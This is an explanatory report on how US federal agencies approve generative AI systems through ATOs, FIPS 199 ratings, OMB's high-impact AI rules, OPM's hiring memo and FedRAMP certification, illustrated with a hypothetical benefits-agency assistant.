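# How US federal agencies decide a generative AI system is safe enough to operate

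## The approvals a federal generative AI system needs

Generative AI systems produce text, images or code in response to a request. Most of the ones US federal agencies use for office work are built on a large language model (LLM), which is trained on text and generates its output piece by piece from probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. Before an agency runs such a system, a senior official must sign an authorization to operate (ATO), a written decision to let the system run and to accept its remaining risk. The ATO comes from computer security law and applies to payroll databases and public websites as much as to AI. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has a second set of rules specifically for AI, with the strictest requirements for uses that can seriously affect people's rights or safety. Since a September 2026 executive order, federal documents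 have often called AI "Super Intelligence", though *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found several departments still using both terms.

### An invented agency and its assistant

A hypothetical benefits agency has 2,000 caseworkers who decide whether people qualify for monthly payments. The agency wants to buy access to a commercial LLM on the vendor's cloud service and connect it to the agency's policy manual. Each caseworker would ask about five questions a day, or about 10,000 in total, such as how soon a claimant must report a new job. For each question, software would search the manual for relevant passages and pass them to the model, which would use them to write an answer.

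The agency is considering three versions of the system. Version 1 drafts answers for staff to read, correct and use. Version 2 takes in a claimant's details and recommends whether to find them eligible. Version 3 can change the case record itself, for example by entering a new income figure or closing a case. All three could use the same model.

### The security track

Congress set the basic duty in the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA). The section of the United States Code headed *Federal agency responsibilities* requires the head of each agency to protect its information and systems in proportion to the harm that could follow from "unauthorized access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification, or destruction". Because that list is limited to unauthorized acts, it does not cover a system that gives a wrong answer to an authorized user. The duty extends to systems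 that a contractor runs for the agency, so the benefits agency remains responsible for security in the vendor's cloud. FedRAMP, a government-wide programme for checking cloud services, helps agencies share that work. Agencies must also test their security controls at least once a year.

Congress left much of the method to OMB and to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department body that writes federal security standards. NIST's method is the Risk Management Framework, which it publishes as SP 800-37. Taken alone, that document is guidance. It binds agencies because OMB, in a policy called Circular A-130, requires them to implement it, as NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018) explains. The framework has seven steps, which NIST's *About the Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016) sets out roughly as follows:

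1. **Prepare:** the agency gets itself ready to manage security and privacy risks.
2. **Categorize:** staff rate the system and its information by the harm that a failure could do.
3. **Select:** they choose controls to protect the system, using a risk assessment.
4. **Implement:** they put the controls in place and document how.
5. **Assess:** assessors check that the controls are in place, work as intended and produce the desired results.
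6. **Authorize:** a senior official decides whether the system may operate.
7. **Monitor:** staff keep watching the controls and the risks for as long as the system runs.

The controls in step 3 come from another NIST publication, SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy safeguards. Some are technical, such as keeping the right logs. Others concern people. *An introduction to ATOs*, a plain-language guide on the government site Digital.gov, gives the example of removing staff members' access when they leave. The higher the rating in step 2, the more controls a system needs. In step 5, the assessors check whether these controls work. For the benefits agency, they would examine safeguards such as logins, logs and encryption, and only incidentally the answers that caseworkers receive.

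Step 6 produces the ATO. NIST's *authorization to operate* glossary entry defines it as a senior federal official's management decision to let a system run and "to explicitly accept the risk" to the agency's operations and assets, individuals, other organisations and the nation. The official accepts that risk based on an agreed set of security and privacy controls.

An authority to operate (ATO) is an official's acceptance of a system's risk, not a finding that the system is safe, although some government descriptions suggest otherwise. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys and runs much of the government's shared technology, explains in *Authority to Operate* that the official signs after an agent certifies that the system has passed all its requirements. On the same page, GSA describes the signature as an acceptance of risk. NIST states that some residual risk remains whatever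 an agency does about its risks. An official may sign while known weaknesses are still open. Many of these go into a plan of action and milestones, which lists weaknesses with owners and dates for fixing them. A weakness that the official accepts as residual risk need not go on that list, but assessors keep it in their reports.

GSA's list of "showstoppers", the faults that stand in the way of its three-year ATO, gives a fair idea of what worries security staff in practice:

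- missing multi-factor authentication
- critical or high-severity vulnerabilities
- flaws that let an attacker run code remotely
- software that its maker no longer supports
- an architecture that the agency has not reviewed and approved
- unencrypted sensitive data

GSA wrote the list for IT systems in general, and it is sensible for that purpose. The benefits agency's assistant could satisfy every item on it and still tell caseworkers the wrong reporting deadline.

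### The AI track

OMB issues binding policies to agencies as memoranda. The main one on agencies' own use of AI is M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which is reproduced in AGORA, a public archive of AI policy. In it, OMB presses agencies to adopt AI faster and sets conditions on how they do so. Each agency must have a Chief AI Officer to oversee its use of AI, and nearly all must publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses.

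The stricter conditions apply to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must follow minimum practices for these uses, including testing before use, a written impact assessment, continued monitoring, human oversight and a way for affected people to appeal. OMB gave agencies a year, until April 2026, to document that they were following these practices, and told them to discontinue any high-impact use that does not comply.

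In an OMB memorandum, "must" creates a duty and "should" makes a recommendation. Under M-25-21, agencies "should" develop a generative AI policy within 270 days, with terms of acceptable use and adequate safeguards. An agency that never wrote one would be ignoring a recommendation, but running a high-impact system without an impact assessment would break a rule.

NIST has also published an AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which is easily confused with the Risk Management Framework in SP 800-37. NIST wrote both as guidance, but OMB requires agencies to follow SP 800-37. The AI RMF is voluntary unless an agency's own policy or a contract adopts it.

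### Where the two tracks meet

Both tracks apply to the same product, but to different parts of it. An ATO covers the whole information system, from the login page to the connection with the vendor. OMB applies M-25-21 only to the functions that rely on AI and leaves general security policy in force, so an agency that satisfies one set of rules must still satisfy the other. OMB also told agencies to revisit their cybersecurity policies, including their rules on authorizing systems, and it requires the monitoring of high-impact AI to cover security as well as performance. AI that is not high-impact gets less scrutiny. If the agency concludes that version 1 merely helps staff and is not high-impact, the minimum practices do not apply, and FISMA deals with unauthorized events. OMB encourages agencies to keep testing the AI they buy, where practicable, but neither FISMA nor the minimum practices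 would require anyone to check how often the drafts are wrong.

The ATO can arguably fill this gap, but only if the authorizing official thinks to ask about accuracy. The standard package contains security and privacy plans, assessment reports on the controls, the plan of action and milestones, and a summary. NIST lets authorizing officials ask for additional information, and an official who demanded error rates before signing would be acting within the role. The official accepts risk to the agency's mission and to individuals, and wrongly refusing someone a benefit harms both.

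### Why a language model fits the process badly

A conventional program that calculates a benefit applies the same formula to the same figures every time. It may have bugs, but once a tester confirms that it gives the right result for an input, it will keep giving that result until somebody changes the program or its data. Much of the approval process relies on that stability, which an LLM undermines in several ways.

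The first concerns how the model produces text. It works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Suppose a caseworker asks how many days a claimant has to report a new job, and the answer so far ends with "within". The model gives "10" a probability of 0.80, "30" a probability of 0.15 and "14" a probability of 0.05. If the manual's rule is 10 days, about 20 of every 100 identical requests that reach this point will produce a wrong deadline.

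Many services have a temperature setting that controls how strongly the model favors the most likely tokens. At temperature *T*, each probability *p* becomes proportional to *p*^(1/*T*). Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the three probabilities before rescaling them to add up to one, which raises "10" from 0.80 to about 0.96 and lowers "30" to about 0.03. As *T* approaches zero, the probability of choosing the most likely token approaches one.

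Setting the temperature to zero does not fully solve the problem. Some vendors do not let customers change the setting. Even at zero, tiny rounding differences, which depend on how the vendor's servers group requests together, can change which option the model picks when two are nearly tied. More importantly, a repeatable answer can still be wrong. If the model had given "30" a probability of 0.80, a temperature of zero would give every caseworker the same wrong deadline.

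Wording changes results too. "How long does she have to report the job?" and "She started work three weeks ago, is she late?" depend on the same rule, but the model calculates its probabilities from different text, and the search step may fetch different pages of the manual for each question. A tester who checks one phrasing learns something about the others, but less than they would learn about other dates by checking one date in a form with a date box.

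A generative AI system can also make errors while every security control works. For example, a caseworker who is authorized to use the assistant logs in with a password and a second factor, over an encrypted connection. Nobody has tampered with the manual, the search finds the correct page, and the logs record the whole exchange. The model still misses an exception in the third paragraph and drafts a letter with the wrong deadline. This error involves none of the harms in the statute, which are unauthorized access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification and destruction, so an incident response team would have nothing to respond to. If 1 percent of the assistant's 10,000 daily answers went wrong in this way, the agency would have 100 such errors a day, or around 25,000 in a working year.

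The vendor, not the agency, holds the model, and may replace it, change its standing instructions or adjust its filters without renaming the service. NIST warned in 2018, before agencies were buying LLMs, that changes by outside providers "can be difficult to detect". Its control catalogue is strongest on ordinary updates, and Release 5.2.0 (NIST, 2025), published that August, focused on making software updates and patches more secure and reliable. An agency can test a patch to its own software before installing it, but a change to a hosted model may reach caseworkers before the agency has tested it. The rules for reopening an approval depend on somebody noticing the change. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), for example, reassesses and reauthorizes a system after a major change, such as a software upgrade or a change in how the system processes information. A new model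 could well qualify as either.

### Secure, accurate, and safe for a use

People tend to fold three different claims into the word "safe", and an approval can support one of them without the others.

A system is secure when only the right people and programs can read it, change it or shut it down. Controls are the evidence that a system is secure. An LLM brings some security problems of its own, notably prompt injection, in which text in the model's input makes it follow instructions its operator did not intend. For example, a line hidden in a document that a claimant uploads could cause this. That kind of failure clearly belongs to the security track, even though the remedies are still immature.

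The assistant is accurate when what the caseworker reads matches the current policy manual. Because its output varies, accuracy has to be measured as a rate over many questions and phrasings, with some uncertainty attached. A secure system can still be inaccurate, like the one that produced the letter with the wrong deadline. An assistant that correctly reported a claimant's income to a caseworker with no right to see it would be accurate but insecure.

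Whether the system is safe for a particular use depends on what happens after an error. Suppose again that 1 percent of answers are wrong, 100 a day, and that caseworkers using version 1 catch nine in ten of them because they know the rules and have the manual open. About ten errors a day then reach letters and phone calls. With version 2, the caseworker sees a recommendation about a whole case, which is harder to check than a single rule and easier to approve without checking, so the share of errors that people catch could fall a good deal. With version 3, a wrong entry might stop a claimant's payment before any staff member has looked at it, and the claimant could lose a month's rent money. These differences could exist even if the security controls were equally sound and the model equally accurate in all three versions.

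## Deciding how much harm the system could do

The agency rates its assistant twice before anyone chooses safeguards. Security staff rate the harm a breach could do, and the agency independently decides whether the use is high-impact AI. OMB describes accepting the risk of an AI use as a separate process from authorizing an information system in a footnote to M-25-21. The assistant could therefore get a moderate security rating and still count as high-impact, or get a high security rating and not count as high-impact.

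### Drawing the boundary

Before rating a system, the agency has to decide which components belong to it. NIST's glossary entry for *system boundary* defines a system as all the components that the authorizing official is to authorize, except connected systems that are authorized separately. SP 800-37, as quoted by Rise8, a company that builds software for government, leaves the choice of components to the agency and adds that those inside a boundary are generally under the same direct management.

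Version 1 of the assistant, which drafts answers for staff to correct, has four main parts:

- **Interface:** the page where caseworkers type questions, and the software behind it that assembles the text for the model.
- **Retrieval store:** a copy of the policy manual, cut into searchable passages.
- **Logs:** the questions, the passages that the search found and the answers.
- **External model service:** the vendor's cloud, which receives each question with its passages and returns a draft.

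The agency runs the interface, the store and the logs and writes the model's standing instructions, so all of these belong inside the boundary. The vendor runs the model service for many customers and has its own security assessment. Agencies would usually treat such a service as external, describe the connection in the assistant's security documents and rely on the vendor's assessment for the rest. That makes sense for security, since the agency cannot inspect the vendor's data centers. But it puts the model, which writes the answers, outside the boundary, and an assessor who works only from the agency's side may never examine it.

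The logs are easy to overlook. A policy manual contains nothing private, but caseworkers will type questions like "Mrs. Alvarez earned $900 in March, does she still qualify?", and after a few months the logs will hold thousands of claimants' details. Some vendors also keep customers' requests for a while to detect misuse. If this vendor does, a second set of logs exists outside the boundary, and the agency needs to know how long the vendor keeps it.

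The case-management system, which holds the official record of each claim, has its own ATO and stays outside the assistant's authorization boundary in all three versions. Version 1 has no link to it. Version 2, which recommends eligibility decisions, would read from it, and version 3 would write to it. An official who authorizes version 3 would also accept risk to records covered by another official's ATO, so the two should discuss that risk.

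### The security category

Agencies rate systems under FIPS 199, a mandatory standard that NIST published as NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004). Staff list the types of information in the system. For each type, they estimate how much harm would follow from a loss of confidentiality (someone sees it who should not), integrity (someone changes or destroys it without authorization) or availability (people cannot get at it when they need it). They write the result as a security category, or SC:

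SC = {(confidentiality, *impact*), (integrity, *impact*), (availability, *impact*)}

Each impact is rated low, moderate or high. A low impact is a limited adverse effect. The agency can still do its main work, though noticeably less well, and any harm to people is minor. A moderate impact is a serious adverse effect, such as significant financial loss or significant harm to people without death or life-threatening injury. A high impact is a severe or catastrophic adverse effect, such as people dying or the agency being unable to perform one of its primary functions.

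NIST also publishes a catalogue of federal information types, SP 800-60, with a recommended rating for each and the reasons for it. The benefits agency would start from those recommendations and adjust them. For version 1, it might plausibly end up here:

| Information in version 1 | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy manual, already public | Not applicable | Moderate | Low |
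| Questions, drafts and logs | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Passwords, keys and settings | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| **Whole system** | **Moderate** | **Moderate** | **Low** |

The manual is already public, so it can't be leaked, but an intruder who changed a deadline in it could mislead 2,000 caseworkers at once. The questions and logs rate moderate for confidentiality because they contain claimants' incomes and family circumstances. All of the information rates low for availability because caseworkers can open the manual themselves if the assistant goes down. The passwords and keys must be protected at the same level as the most sensitive information they give access to.

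The bottom row shows the highest rating in each column, which NIST calls the high water mark. Under a companion standard, FIPS 200, the highest of those three ratings is the system's overall level, so version 1 is a moderate system. That level determines the system's starting set of controls and guides which FedRAMP certification class the agency looks for in a cloud service.

Managers can raise a rating. In one of NIST's examples, managers raise the confidentiality rating of a power plant's control system from low to moderate because a leak of system-level information could do more damage than the first rating implied. The benefits agency could likewise raise integrity to high if it distrusted the model. This would add security controls, such as tighter access limits and stricter logging, but it wouldn't reduce the number of mistakes the model makes.

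FIPS 199 rates how bad a breach would be if one happened, and leaves its likelihood to a later risk assessment, so the model's error rate doesn't affect the rating. If the agency switched to a model that was wrong 20 times as often, the incomes in the logs would be just as private and the manual just as important, and version 1 would still be rated moderate, moderate, low.

### Whether a wrong answer is a loss of integrity

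Of the three ratings, integrity comes closest to covering a fluent wrong answer. The statute that NIST quotes in FIPS 199 leaves some room for this reading because it refers to guarding against "improper" modification of information. A model that changes "10 days" in the manual to "30 days" in a letter has arguably modified the information improperly.

NIST narrows this considerably in its next sentence, which defines a loss of integrity as "unauthorized" modification or destruction. When version 1 drafts a wrong letter, it produces new, false text without altering existing text, so the better reading is that the wrong letter is not an integrity loss.

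As a result, FIPS 199 treats two errors with the same effect differently. If an attacker gets into the data store and changes the deadline to 30 days, the agency has suffered a loss of integrity, and its incident team must respond. If the model writes "30" because it sampled an unlikely token, the claimant receives the same letter, but no security loss has occurred under FIPS 199.

Version 3 is harder to classify. If it enters the wrong income in a case record, it modifies stored information. The agency gave the software permission to write to that field, but no person approved that particular figure, so a security officer could defend calling the change authorized or unauthorized. I don't expect the choice to alter the category much, though, because staff have to rate the harm from tampering with income records in any case.

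NIST nearly addressed this problem in a footnote. It acknowledged that running programs could have security categories of their own, as information does, but "in the interest of simplification" it assumed that the information's ratings would already capture the worst case. That assumption is fair for a payroll program, since the damage it can do depends largely on the data it handles, but less so for an LLM. Versions 2 and 3 would handle the same claimants' records and could easily receive the same category, although version 2 makes a recommendation and version 3 can stop a payment.

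FIPS 199 allows agencies to develop additional designators at their discretion, so the benefits agency could record the difference by adding one for harm from inaccurate output. It would have to invent the scale, and no standard set of controls would be tied to the rating.

### When AI counts as high-impact

M-25-21 deals with the gap more directly, because OMB bases the rating on what the agency does with the output. The memo is dated April 3, 2025, and was still the governing text in late August 2026. The Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring policy, cites it without amendment in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026) and accepts that M-25-21 controls if the two memos conflict.

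Under M-25-21, AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" in at least one of six areas:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to programmes such as education, housing, credit and employment
- access to critical government services or resources
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
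- strategic assets, including sensitive or classified information

Most disputes are about the words "principal basis", which OMB does not define. The definition refers to "a" principal basis, which need not be the only one, so a decision could rest on both an AI score and an interview. OMB accepts in a footnote that AI can be part of a sensitive process without meeting the definition if the decision does not rest on its output. But OMB also says that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so an agency cannot escape the definition just by having an employee click "approve".

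To make the judgment easier, OMB lists 15 categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact. They fall roughly into these groups:

- **Physical safety:** infrastructure, emergency services, traffic control, food safety, robots, vehicles, weapons, dangerous chemicals and biological agents, and the design of equipment whose failure could endanger people.
- **Health care:** the medical functions of devices, diagnosis, treatment, and decisions about care or costs in health insurance.
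- **Policing and borders:** identifying suspects, forecasting crime, monitoring social media, bail and parole, assessing foreign nationals, and picking people out of a crowd by their faces or other biometrics.
- **Security and trade:** access to government buildings, sanctions and export controls.
- **Speech:** removing protected speech or limiting its reach.
- **Benefits and services:** applications, decisions on claims, continued eligibility, fraud detection and penalties.
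- **Federal employment:** screening, hiring, pay, performance management and discipline.
- **Translation:** where the translated response is legally binding or the exchange directly informs an agency decision.

The benefits agency's system could fall into the translation category without anyone planning it, because an LLM that answers questions about a manual can usually translate too. If a caseworker pastes in a claimant's statement in Spanish and relies on the English version to decide the case, that use is presumed high-impact. The agency would have to block translation, forbid it or assess it.

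OMB worded the presumption rather awkwardly, because the list covers uses in which AI "serves as a principal basis" for a decision, and whether it does is half of what an agency is trying to determine. Elsewhere in the memo, OMB applies the presumption to everything in the listed categories. OPM follows that broader reading and treats a use in a listed category as high-impact until the agency documents why the definition does not fit.

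To rebut the presumption, an appropriate agency official must explain in writing why the use does not meet the definition and send the explanation to the Chief AI Officer, who must give it to OMB on request. The agency must also publish a summary with its justification. Neither OMB nor the Chief AI Officer has to approve the determination beforehand, although the Chief AI Officer can overturn it at any time. So the person who wants to use the tool may well write the case for exempting it, unless the agency arranges otherwise.

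### Pilots and national security systems

A pilot of a high-impact use is exempt from the minimum practices if it meets four conditions. It must be limited in scale and duration. The Chief AI Officer must certify it, and the certification must be tracked centrally. Where possible, people who may interact with the AI must be able to opt in and out, with enough notice to make an informed choice. The agency must still apply the minimum practices where practicable.

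OMB did not define "limited" in numbers. A three-month trial with 50 caseworkers would clearly qualify, and a two-year trial with 1,500 of the agency's 2,000 caseworkers should not. The memo leaves the cases in between to the Chief AI Officer.

M-25-21 does not cover AI that is a component of a national security system, a legal category that includes intelligence work, weapons, and military command and control. Other policies govern those systems, and FIPS 199 does not apply to them either. An ordinary personnel tool at the Defense Department is still subject to the memo, because the exclusion depends on the system rather than on who owns it. Intelligence agencies have a broader exemption, under which OMB encourages them to follow the minimum practices but does not require it.

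### The minimum practices

For every high-impact use that is not exempt, M-25-21 has seven minimum practices:

1. **Testing before deployment.** The agency tests the AI in a way that reflects the results it expects in real use, and prepares a plan to reduce the risks. If it cannot see inside the model, it can send questions to the service and check the answers.
2. **An AI impact assessment.** The document covers the purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data and the model's fitness for the job, the possible effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs, and a schedule for reassessment. An independent reviewer within the agency, who had no part in developing the AI, comments on it. The person who accepts the risk then signs it.
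3. **Continued monitoring.** Staff look for declining performance, security problems and harmful effects, including any that follow from a change in the AI or in how people use it.
4. **Training.** The people who operate the AI learn to interpret its output and handle its risks, with training specific to that system.
5. **Human oversight.** The agency assigns accountability for the use and, where practicable, builds in a fail-safe that limits significant harm.
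6. **Remedies and appeals.** People affected by an AI-enabled decision can get a timely human review and, when appropriate, appeal. An existing appeals process can serve.
7. **Feedback.** Users and the public have a way to comment, where appropriate, and the agency takes their comments into account.

These practices cover errors that the security category does not. An agency that completes the testing and the impact assessment will almost certainly learn how often version 2 recommends rejecting an eligible claimant. The Chief AI Officer can waive a practice for a particular use, but only with a written justification.

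Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to document these practices for their high-impact uses or stop them. Some instead reclassified uses as not high-impact. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found that the Energy Department had done this for two uses at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with an AI-powered records system. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies.

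The Energy Department did not explain its decision to FedScoop, but the decision may well have been right. Copilot is a general assistant, and most of what people do with it has no significant effect on anyone's rights or safety. Such products are also hard to classify, because OMB's definition applies to a specific use and people can use a general assistant in many different ways.

### What changed from the 2024 rules

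The high-impact category replaced two categories from the Biden administration, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI. OMB had set these out in M-24-10, issued in March 2024, with a list of presumed uses for each. Much of M-24-10 survived. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026), written for the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, found impact assessments, testing, training and human oversight in both M-24-10 and the memo that replaced it. The phrase "principal basis" also comes from M-24-10, so the argument over it predates the Trump administration.

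People affected by such AI lost the most. Under M-24-10, agencies had to give the public plain-language notice of it, and for rights-impacting uses they had to tell affected individuals and let them opt out. Langevin found that M-25-21 replaced the notice with a looser duty to seek feedback and dropped the opt-out, leaving people to appeal after a decision has gone against them. The pilot exemption is new, and the list of presumed uses shrank a little. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that election infrastructure and copying a person's likeness without consent are no longer on it.

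M-24-10, archived by AGORA as *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), made Chief AI Officers responsible for helping authorizing officials evaluate ATOs for risks from the use of AI. OMB left that duty out of M-25-21, though authorizing officials can still ask Chief AI Officers for help.

### Classifying versions 1 and 2

Version 2 is easier to classify. It recommends whether to find a claimant eligible, so it falls in the benefits category and is presumed high-impact. A wrong recommendation could affect someone's access to a critical government service. To rebut the presumption, the agency would have to show that caseworkers decide each case from the file and would reach the same result without the recommendation. But then the agency would have little reason to pay for the recommendations. It should treat version 2 as high-impact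 and follow the minimum practices.

Version 1 answers questions about the rules. A caseworker might ask how soon claimants must report a new job, check the draft answer against the manual, and then write to the claimant. The letter is based on the manual, and the draft only saves some searching and typing. Nobody has decided a claim, and the benefits category arguably does not apply. The agency could reasonably conclude that version 1 is not high-impact. It would be wise to record its reasons, because answering a question such as "is she late?" comes close to deciding on a penalty.

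This assumes caseworkers check the drafts. Suppose checking one properly takes four minutes, the caseworker has 40 seconds, and after a month of good answers nearly everyone is sending drafts out unchanged. Version 1 would still be officially described as having a human make every decision, but in practice the model's text would determine the letter.

The share of drafts that staff accept is nearly useless as evidence of how well they catch errors. Suppose, as before, that 100 of 10,000 drafts a day are wrong. If they changed nothing else, caseworkers who caught 90 of the wrong drafts would accept 99.1 percent of all drafts, and those who caught only 10 would accept 99.9 percent. Ordinary edits to tone and spelling would hide that difference of less than one percentage point.

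The two groups differ in how many of the wrong drafts they catch. The agency could measure this by planting, say, 200 drafts with known errors and intercepting any that a caseworker tried to send. The careful group would catch about 180 and the careless group about 20. If the agency's result were near 20, I do not see how it could honestly claim that its staff, and not the model, were supplying the basis for the letters.

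### The argument over OPM's hiring memo

In a memo of August 27, 2026, OPM named four uses of AI in hiring that it considers generally not high-impact: drafting material such as job announcements, supporting the evaluation of applicants, checking files before a final offer, and analyzing completed hiring in aggregate. Supporting the evaluation of applicants includes screening résumés and summarizing candidates, although OMB lists pre-employment screening among the uses it presumes to be high-impact.

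In OPM's view, whether an AI's output is a principal basis for a decision depends on what justifies the decision. If an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result, that review justifies the decision, so the output is generally not a principal basis. For résumé screening, OPM requires that the AI's summary point back to the applicant's documents, and that the official consider the whole application and justify the decision from it. The agency must also check accuracy by sampling, paying particular attention to decisions that would remove an applicant.

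OPM wants to speed up hiring, which took 87 days on average according to its *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*. *Hey Siri* blames slow adoption of AI partly on agencies that were "overly cautious" about the high-impact standard. The criticism is fair for some uses. For example, the law already requires a human to review an AI-drafted position description before anyone relies on it, so an impact assessment would add little. OPM also reminds agencies that high-impact status does not prohibit a use.

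Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected to their effect on screening. In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), Anex-Ries said that a tool can strongly influence an outcome without being labeled high-impact. A summary and recommendation about a candidate will "pretty logically" strongly affect who gets the job, yet under OPM's approach the minimum practices need not apply. Anex-Ries saw the same reasoning in AI inventories, where many agencies had concluded that a tool was not high-impact because it did not make the decision directly.

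I think the objection is strongest where OPM's conditions conflict with its purpose. Suppose an official has 300 applications and needs six minutes to read each one, or 30 hours in all. Reading one-minute AI summaries instead would take five hours. The agency saves those 25 hours only if the official stops reading the full applications, but OPM's conditions require the official to consider them. Good references back to the documents could still save some of that time by shortening the reading. But omissions are hard to catch this way, because if the summary leaves out a qualification, it has no reference to the missing line.

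An agency may also decide that its human review works before testing it. Showing that the review works lets the agency avoid the minimum practices, which include testing, so it may have only a written description of the review to rely on. OPM's model wording for determinations partly addresses this by committing the agency to revisit the decision if tests or audits show that the review is not working as documented, but that helps only if someone runs the tests or audits.

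The most useful part of the memo for the benefits agency is a limit OPM places on its own argument. OPM calls the inquiry "functional, not formal". If officials in practice ratify AI output without independently reviewing the record, the output is a principal basis and the use must be treated as high-impact, even if a review step exists on paper. The memo covers hiring, and OPM presents it as its own view, developed in consultation with OMB, not as an official OMB determination. But the same reasoning applies to benefits, and it would make version 1 high-impact in an office where staff send out drafts about claimants' cases without reading them.

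Before it commits itself, the agency can test how well its caseworkers catch errors in the system's drafts. It could run version 1 as a certified pilot with 50 caseworkers for 60 working days. At five questions each per day, they would see 15,000 drafts, enough to hide 200 planted errors. If they caught 90 percent of those errors, the margin of error would be about four percentage points, and the agency would have a factual basis for its written determination. If they caught half, the agency should classify version 1 as high-impact or give caseworkers more time to check.

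## Checking the vendor's cloud service through FedRAMP

The benefits agency has a moderate rating for version 1 of its assistant and now needs a cloud service to supply the model. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which GSA runs, gathers evidence about a commercial cloud service once so that every agency that wants the service can use that evidence. OMB's *M-24-15 Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)* states that the programme's primary purpose is to help agencies choose cloud services with "appropriate safeguards for the security of the information they process". A FedRAMP certification therefore concerns how well the vendor protects the claimants' details that caseworkers type in, not whether the model gives correct answers from the policy manual.

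### What an agency reuses

An agency that buys a certified service still has to complete its own ATO. FedRAMP certifies the vendor's service, and the agency's authorizing official accepts the risk of using it for a particular purpose, with particular data and settings. FedRAMP warns agencies never to write a standalone ATO for a cloud service, so the benefits agency would authorize its assistant and record the model service as external.

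FedRAMP's *Initial Agency Authorization* describes the steps in order. The agency defines the use, the data and any prohibited uses, and rates its own system. It then compares the certification packages of suitable services, which contain the providers' security evidence and the assessors' findings. Before choosing one, staff read the provider's Secure Configuration Guide to learn which settings the agency must get right. They then set up the service, test the controls the agency is responsible for, finish the ATO and send FedRAMP a copy of the ATO letter.

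The agency's tests cover logins, logs, security settings, and whether staff can respond to an incident or restore the service. FedRAMP says the service "must still perform the work the agency needs", but it lists no test for that, so an agency could complete every item in the guidance without asking the model a policy question.

### The change of name and the four classes

On May 4, 2026, FedRAMP changed the label on listings in its Marketplace, the public catalogue of cloud services, from "authorization" to "certification". FedRAMP said it did this to avoid confusion with an agency's authorization to operate, according to *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026*, a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The statute still refers to a "FedRAMP authorization", and a certification counts as one, according to *FedRAMP Compliance 2026*, a guide by the consultancy Elevate Consult.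 Vendors' older announcements also use the old terms. A "FedRAMP Moderate authorization" corresponds roughly to what FedRAMP now calls a Class C certification.

The classes are part of the Consolidated Rules for 2026, which FedRAMP released on June 24 to replace requirements scattered across guidance documents and FAQs. The rules become mandatory for everyone on January 1, 2027 (FedRAMP, *Propelling Change*, 2026) and stay valid until the end of 2028 (FedRAMP, *Initial Outcome from RFC-0022 Leveraging External Frameworks*, 2026).

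The third column of this table gives the uses for which FedRAMP considers each class adequate. The last column gives the evidence that FedRAMP (2026) asks for on each Key Security Indicator under 20x, its newer certification path. A Key Security Indicator is a short statement of a security outcome that the provider must show.

| Class | Former level | Adequate for | Evidence on each indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
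| A | None (entry level) | Pilots, setup and testing, or uses with negligible risk | Automated checks and past results optional |
| B | Low | Most low-impact systems, and some moderate or high ones with extra safeguards | One automated check and past results recommended |
| C | Moderate | Most low- or moderate-impact systems, and some high ones with extra safeguards | Two automated checks and six months of results required |
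| D | High | Most systems at any level | Four automated checks and 18 months of results required |

A new service can enter Class C or D without the full history if the provider has the measuring tools in place and agrees to build up the record.

A provider in a higher class supplies more evidence, more often, but its service is not necessarily more secure. FedRAMP notes that many companies with first-rate security programmes will pay only for Class A or B, to keep their government prices close to their commercial ones. It also tells agencies not to treat the classes as replacements for low, moderate and high, which describe an agency's own system. The Marketplace blurs this distinction with labels such as "Class C (Moderate)".

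A Class C service would be the obvious choice for version 1. A Class B service might be enough if the agency added a safeguard, such as software that strips names and incomes from each question before sending it to the service. Class A would suit a demonstration using the public manual, but not the pilot with 50 caseworkers, because the caseworkers would be asking about real claimants. FedRAMP (2026) advises agencies not to authorize a Class A service for more than 12 months unless the provider is seeking a higher class.

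### Rev5, 20x and the independent assessor

Providers can earn a certification in two ways. The older path, Rev5, is named after the fifth revision of NIST's control catalogue, SP 800-53. The provider documents how it meets a long list of controls and usually needs an agency sponsor, which FedRAMP describes as the first agency to grant the service an ATO using FedRAMP's standards. FedRAMP notes that providers typically also build a separate government version of the product, with its own infrastructure and compliance staff. A young AI company with no federal customers could struggle to find a sponsor or build a separate version.

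GSA announced the 20x path in March 2025. Providers apply directly to FedRAMP, without a sponsor, and submit measured results in place of much of the written description. FedRAMP describes Rev5 as a point-in-time assessment that relies mainly on paperwork, and 20x as proof that the provider keeps validating its security. FedRAMP is retiring Rev5, which may bias its comparison. Still, software that keeps rechecking each security indicator should catch a fault that appears soon after an assessment ends.

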